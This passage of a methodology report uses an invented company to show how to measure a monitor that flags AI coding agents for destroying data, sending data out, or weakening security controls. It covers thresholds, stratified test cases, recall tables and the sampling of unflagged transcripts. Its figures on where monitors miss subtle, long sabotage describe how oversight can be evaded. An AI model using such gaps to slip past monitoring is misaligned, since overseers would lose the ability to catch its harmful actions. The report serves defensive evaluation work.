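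The company defines a transcript as bad if an agent, without authorization, destroys data, sends data outside the company or weakens a security control. Each unit is a whole run, from the user's request to the last action, including the actions of any other agents started during the run.

The plan also has to define what counts as a catch. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a language model judging its conversations. In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected fault. None of the notes raised an alarm, because the developers had never connected the judge's scores to the check that could fail a conversation. An evaluator who read the notes would have thought the system sensitive, even though it gave users no protection. The company therefore counts a bad transcript as caught only if it enters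 the reviewer's queue.

Finally, the company limits its claim to its coding agents, in the versions it tested. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people can run identical software and see very different failure rates because they use it differently. The results will therefore not apply to a customer service agent with the same monitor. The company writes all of this down before anyone sees a result.

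### Fix the threshold on separate benign traffic

If a monitor's true false positive rate is q, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent benign transcripts is (1 − q)^n. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So after a test with no false alarms, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Zero false alarms in 300 benign transcripts shows only that the rate is below about 1%, at that confidence level. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 benign transcripts with no false alarms.

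Samples of that size take less work to review than it might seem. Almost all ordinary traffic is benign, so the company can run the monitor on a large random sample and have people read only the transcripts it flags. A few undetected bad transcripts in the sample hardly affect the result.

The company wants two thresholds. One should keep the false positive rate below 0.1%, for comparison with other monitors, and the other should fill the review budget. If it set the first at the score that exactly 100 of 100,000 transcripts exceed, the true rate would be above 0.1% about half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure in a simulation and proposes leaving a margin. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, no more than 83 of the 100,000 may exceed the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification*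 (2018) explains that there is also a minimum sample size, because with too few benign cases even a threshold above every score can't give that confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 benign cases.

The review threshold needs no margin, because flagging slightly more transcripts than budgeted only lengthens the review queue. The company sets it at the score that 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts exceed.

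Choosing among several monitors takes more data than evaluating one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, calculate that bounding the error rate at 1% requires 299 error-free cases for one system, but 528 for each of ten systems if all ten bounds must hold at once.

The company then measures both rates on another 100,000 transcripts from later months. The strict threshold flags 85 benign ones, or 0.085%, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.11%. The review threshold flags 1,000, or 1.0%, with an interval of 0.94% to 1.06%. The company calculates these intervals as if the transcripts were independent. If a few projects produce most of the false alarms, it should resample whole projects instead, which will usually widen the intervals.

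### Draw the bad transcripts like a survey sample

In its first draft, the company plans 600 constructed cases of misbehavior: 30 scenarios, with 20 transcripts of each. That sounds like plenty, but results within a scenario will tend to be alike, just as they are for transcripts from the same model. The number of independent transcripts that would carry the same information is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

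where n is the total, m is the number of transcripts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same). With ρ at 0.5, the 600 transcripts are worth 600/10.5, or about 57. If the monitor caught 80% of them, the 95% interval would be 68% to 88%, whereas 600 independent transcripts would give 77% to 83%.

| Scenarios | Transcripts of each | Total | Effective sample |
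|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 57 |
| 30 | 40 | 1,200 | 59 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 109 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 200 |

Doubling the number of transcripts gains almost nothing. Spreading the same 600 over four times as many scenarios more than triples the effective sample, so the company chooses the last row. (The value of 0.5 is a guess, which it should check in a pilot and replace if wrong.)

The next decision is which scenarios to write. Red teams usually write whatever they think of, so their results reflect their own interests and habits. A survey researcher would first divide the population into groups, or strata, and decide how many cases to draw from each. The company uses four variables:

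- **Harm:** destroying data, sending it out, or weakening a security control.
- **Setting:** a test environment or a live system.
- **Length:** short or very long transcripts.
- **Difficulty:** open misbehavior, or misbehavior that looks like ordinary work.

This gives 24 combinations, with five scenarios in each.

Four people write 30 scenarios each, without seeing one another's work, and each covers short, long, open and subtle cases. If one person wrote a whole stratum, that writer's habits could be mistaken for a property of the stratum. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that language models could identify who had written many of the examples in their training data, and often did worse on examples from new writers. It recommends that test sets include examples from people who wrote none of the training data.

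The company also withholds examples of one kind of harm, weakening security controls, from the developers who tune the monitor. This tests whether the monitor can recognize misbehavior it was not adjusted to find. Scores tend to fall on such tests. Fomin found that AUROC dropped by 8 to 16.5 points on unfamiliar datasets across four language models, and standard remedies such as reweighting the training data did not eliminate the drop.

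Before the monitor runs, two people separately check that every case contains the harm its writer intended. Published test sets can include many cases that don't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged only one a clear violation. The second checker is needed because one person can miss faults. When two people labeled the same 80 conversations in Zhang and colleagues' study, one found 15 faulty and the other nine, and seven of their eight disagreements were real faults that one of them had overlooked.

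### Likely cases or the hardest cases

People disagree about how many hard cases to include. Software testers distinguish operational testing, which samples cases in proportion to how often they occur in use, from debug testing, which looks for failures wherever they may be.

People who favor testing likely cases argue that a fault matters only in proportion to how often it causes failures. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many, so testers who only counted faults would misdirect their effort.

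Some evidence for this view comes from language models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to predict whether each kind of misbehavior would become more or less common after release. Among kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the predicted direction was correct 92% of the time. Predictions based on prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave were correct 54% of the time, which is close to guessing.

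For GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model, and one kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

The best argument for testing the hardest cases is that a sample of likely cases would contain no catastrophes, and one catastrophe may be too many. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) adds that testers often don't know precisely how people will use a system. This is an even bigger problem for monitors. The company can sample its ordinary traffic, but it can't list the misbehavior that its agents will commit next year, and an agent that meant to do harm would have no reason to choose each action as often as it occurred in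 the past.

Some researchers use extrapolation to estimate risks from rare cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts risks in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, assuming that both involve the same kinds of request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) predicted the worst results on unseen requests fairly reliably. But it randomly divided 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests between the test data and the "unseen" set, so most of the unseen requests probably closely resembled requests in the test data. Neither method would help much with a kind of sabotage unlike any test case.

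Zhao and Williams and colleagues both point to the compromise of testing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results to match their true frequencies. This is sound when somebody knows those frequencies. The company has at least a rough record of careless accidents, but it has none of sabotage, so any weights for sabotage would be invented.

The company measures the false positive rate on likely cases, since it can sample them, and recall on strata that include hard cases. For accidents, it may use a weighted average of recall across strata. For sabotage, it should base its decision on the stratum with the lowest recall, because a monitor can have a good average and still miss one kind of sabotage.

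The company has to fix its strata in advance and defend them, because otherwise someone could keep inventing harder strata until recall reaches zero. The METR tester who spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitor came close to doing this. Griffin and colleagues call such a defense a legitimacy argument, meaning an explicit case for why results on the test transcripts support a conclusion about the monitor in deployment. They add that even unedited transcripts from the real agent do not guarantee that the measured miss rate will match the miss rate in deployment. For each stratum, the company writes a paragraph on why its agents might plausibly behave this way and how the test cases differ from what the agents would really do.

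### Report strata before averages

These are the invented monitor's results by length and difficulty, with 95% intervals. Each stratum has 150 transcripts, worth about 50 independent ones.

| Constructed cases | Recall at the strict threshold | Recall at the review budget |
|---|---|---|
| Open, short | 88% (76–94%) | 96% (87–99%) |
| Open, long | 66% (52–78%) | 84% (71–92%) |
| Subtle, short | 44% (31–58%) | 70% (56–81%) |
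| Subtle, long | 22% (13–35%) | 50% (37–63%) |
| Equal weights | 55% (48–62%) | 75% (69–80%) |

The last row depends on an assumed mix of cases that nobody can verify. If 70% of real cases were open and short, 10% open and long, 15% subtle and short, and 5% subtle and long, recall at the review budget would be 89%. If those shares were 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%, it would be 69%. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) similarly argues that the best testing plan for one pattern of use can do badly under another, so when the pattern is unknown, it may be wiser to choose a plan that does reasonably well under many. The company reports the average with equal weights and labels it as an equal-weight average.

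The company reports results for broader strata, with similar tables for harm and setting, rather than singling out the worst of the 24 combinations. Each combination has 25 transcripts, which carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Even if true recall were 75% everywhere, the lowest of the 24 results would typically be around 45% by chance. If one combination looks alarming, the company writes new scenarios for it and tests again.

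Recall at the review budget is 69% on the harm the developers never saw and 78% on the other two. The interval for this 9-point difference runs from about −4 to 22 points, so the monitor may or may not have become too specialized.

The company also has 24 natural cases from its incident log. The monitor catches 17 at the review budget (71%, interval 51% to 85%) and 11 at the strict threshold (46%, interval 28% to 65%). The company reports these rates separately because 24 natural cases would have little effect on a rate that combined them with 600 constructed ones. The natural rates are close to the constructed average, which is mildly reassuring, but the log includes only misbehavior that somebody noticed.

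#### Compare with simple detectors

The company now runs its trivial baselines on the same transcripts. The best is a bag-of-words classifier, tested on scenarios it was not trained on. At the review budget, the classifier catches 300 of the 600 bad transcripts and the monitor catches 450, which is 25 percentage points more. The monitor also catches 180 (60%) of the 300 that the classifier misses.

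Comparing language model judges with a simple detector can change which monitor to choose. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested ways to detect agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. On one of its two benchmarks, no language model judge had an AUROC above 0.65, while a simple detector based on word frequencies had 0.83. Across the study, such detectors found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge at the same flag rate.

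An evaluation needs to compare the monitor with random flagging at the same rate. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stops an agent from answering when its work looks unreliable. About 4 points of an apparent 23-point improvement came from recognizing bad work, and stopping the same number of answers at random would have produced the rest. In another comparison, the monitor did worse than chance. Of the 186 answers it stopped, 100 would have been wrong, compared with about 130 if the 186 had been chosen at random.

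### Check what the monitor did not flag

The company deploys the monitor at the review threshold. After a year, the monitor has flagged 10,000 of a million transcripts, and the reviewer has confirmed that 12 of the flagged transcripts are bad. The company now needs to estimate how many bad transcripts the monitor missed.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from flagged transcripts, however many there are, put no useful limit on the number of bad transcripts that went unflagged. So the company draws 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts at random, and the reviewer spends 500 hours on them and finds nothing bad.

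By the rule of three, the share of bad transcripts among the unflagged is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That still allows for up to 990 misses among the 990,000 unflagged transcripts. With only 12 catches, recall could be as low as about 1.2%. This limit assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad transcript. If the reviewer catches only 80% of seeded cases, the limit rises to about 1,240 misses.

Reading more transcripts would help, but the upper bound on misses would fall slowly. To be 95% confident that there were fewer than 10 misses, the company would have to read about 256,000 unflagged transcripts and find no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no other procedure can do much better. Any method that gives a valid guarantee wherever the misses are, and usually succeeds when there are none, requires reading a number of transcripts proportional to the size of the unflagged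 pool divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. With 5% error rates, the company would have to read at least 89,000 transcripts on average.

#### Recall in legal document review

Lawyers have long faced the same problem in lawsuits where one side has to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. They use software or keyword searches to find likely documents, and the court may want to know what share of the relevant ones they found. Lawyers usually estimate that share from random samples of both the retrieved and unretrieved documents, as in the correction for verification bias.

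Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example of how estimating recall from samples can mislead. A search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant, so true recall is 25%. With samples of 100 from each group, the average estimate is 31%, and about 5% of the time the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, so estimated recall is 100%. If the evaluator read only 20 unretrieved documents, that would happen 54% of the time. As Webber points out, people who evaluate their own searches and report only the estimate therefore have an incentive to sample less.

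Reporting an interval removes the incentive to use a small sample, because a smaller sample makes the interval wider. The common normal approximation often gives an interval that is too narrow here, and Webber recommends a Bayesian interval that, on average, contains the true recall about as often as it should. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a lower bound with a guarantee, which suits a safety claim better.

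It also helps to state plainly what a sample can show. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for advertising a "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" when they mean only that they use a random sample of 385 documents. That margin applies to the share of documents that are relevant. If the company read 385 unflagged transcripts and found nothing bad, it could still have missed about 7,700 bad ones.

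The methods of document review transfer well to monitoring, but monitoring needs larger samples because sabotage is so rare. About 4% of the documents in Webber's example are relevant, and sabotage may be thousands of times rarer than that.

#### Sampling by score

With a random sample, most of the labeling effort goes to transcripts that nobody suspects. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) describes a method that selects likelier cases more often and corrects for this afterwards. A transcript that had a 1 in 7 chance of selection counts as seven. The method also adjusts the selection chances as labels come in.

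Suppose the monitor missed 8 bad transcripts, and the company divides the unflagged ones by score and again reads 3,000:

| Score | Transcripts | Number read | Real misses | What one find stands for | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,500 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 300 |
| Low | 880,000 | 500 | 1 | 1,760 | 5,280 |

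The chance of finding at least one miss is now 57%, compared with 2.4% for the plain random sample. The company could learn from a miss and perhaps lower the threshold. But its guarantee is now weaker, because it checked very few of the low-scoring transcripts, and over 5,000 of them could be bad. Finding just one bad transcript among them would also raise the estimate by 1,760.

Sampling by score is good for finding misses, and for estimating recall when most misses have fairly high scores. It does little to find cases the monitor can't recognize, because those get low scores. The company can partly compensate by also ranking the transcripts with a monitor built on a different model, and by reading a random sample. Splitting the reading evenly between score-based and random samples seems a reasonable start.

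### Why the flag rate does not reveal the base rate

There is a tempting shortcut. The monitor's flags are a mixture of true and false alarms, so anyone who knows its error rates should be able to work out how many transcripts are bad without reading any. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical tests in 1978, and researchers now apply it to language models that act as judges, for example in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In this report's terms, it is

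base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

The formula works well enough for common events. If a monitor flags 10% of transcripts, has a recall of 20% and has no false positives, half of all transcripts are bad.

Estimating the base rate from the flag rate doesn't work for the invented company. The flag rate is 1.00% and the measured false positive rate is also 1.0%, so the estimated base rate is zero, although the reviewer has already found 12 bad transcripts. The false positive rate could be from 0.94% to 1.06%. With a recall of 75%, the estimate is about 810 bad transcripts in the million at the low end of that range and about −810 at the high end. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false positive rate.

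Bad transcripts add only recall × base rate to the flag rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that is 0.00075 percentage points, while the false positive rate is uncertain by 0.06 points either way, or 80 times as much. Whenever the false positive rate is uncertain by more than the base rate, the formula's result mostly reflects that uncertainty. The company would need about 680 million benign transcripts to shrink the uncertainty to 0.00075 points. Even then, chance alone would change the yearly number of false alarms by about 200 in either direction.

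According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when a monitor's recall is not much higher than its false positive rate, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the monitor flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. The check that Zhang and colleagues studied flagged nothing in one batch of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 faults.

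If the company uses the formula for common, minor misbehavior, its interval should include the uncertainty in both the error rates and the flag rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that compares comments on scientific papers. It repeatedly redraws both the papers and the model's error rates, recalculating the estimate each time. Redrawing whole papers accounts for the similarity of comments on the same paper, and the company could redraw whole scenarios or projects for the same reason. The method still assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere, but the table of strata shows that this monitor's error rates differ between strata.

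### The reporting table

The company can now report its results on one page. The text above the table gives the definition of harm, the unit, the versions of the monitor and agents, the dates, the weights, and the legitimacy argument for each stratum. The table starts with coverage, as GovAI recommends, because the monitor reads only 97% of runs and the other figures don't apply to the rest. It shows precision at three base rates across the company's range. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which account for similarity between transcripts from the same scenario.

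| | Strict threshold (FPR limit of 0.1%) | Review budget (10,000 flags per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 97% of runs | 97% of runs |
| Measured false positive rate | 0.085% (0.07–0.11%) | 1.0% (0.94–1.06%) |
| Recall, worst constructed stratum (subtle, long) | 22% (13–35%) | 50% (37–63%) |
| Recall, all constructed cases, equal weights | 55% (48–62%) | 75% (69–80%) |
| Recall, natural cases | 11 of 24, 46% (28–65%) | 17 of 24, 71% (51–85%) |
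| Gain over the best trivial baseline | 30 points (23–37) | 25 points (18–32) |
| Recall on cases that baseline misses | 43% (36–51%) | 60% (50–69%) |
| Precision if 1 in 1,000 is bad | 39% | 7% |
| Precision if 1 in 10,000 is bad | 6% | 0.7% |
| Precision if 1 in 100,000 is bad | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| Reviewer's recall on seeded cases | Not measured | 40 of 50, 80% (67–89%) |
| Random check of unflagged transcripts | Not done | None bad in 3,000; up to 990 misses, or 1,240 allowing for reviewer error |
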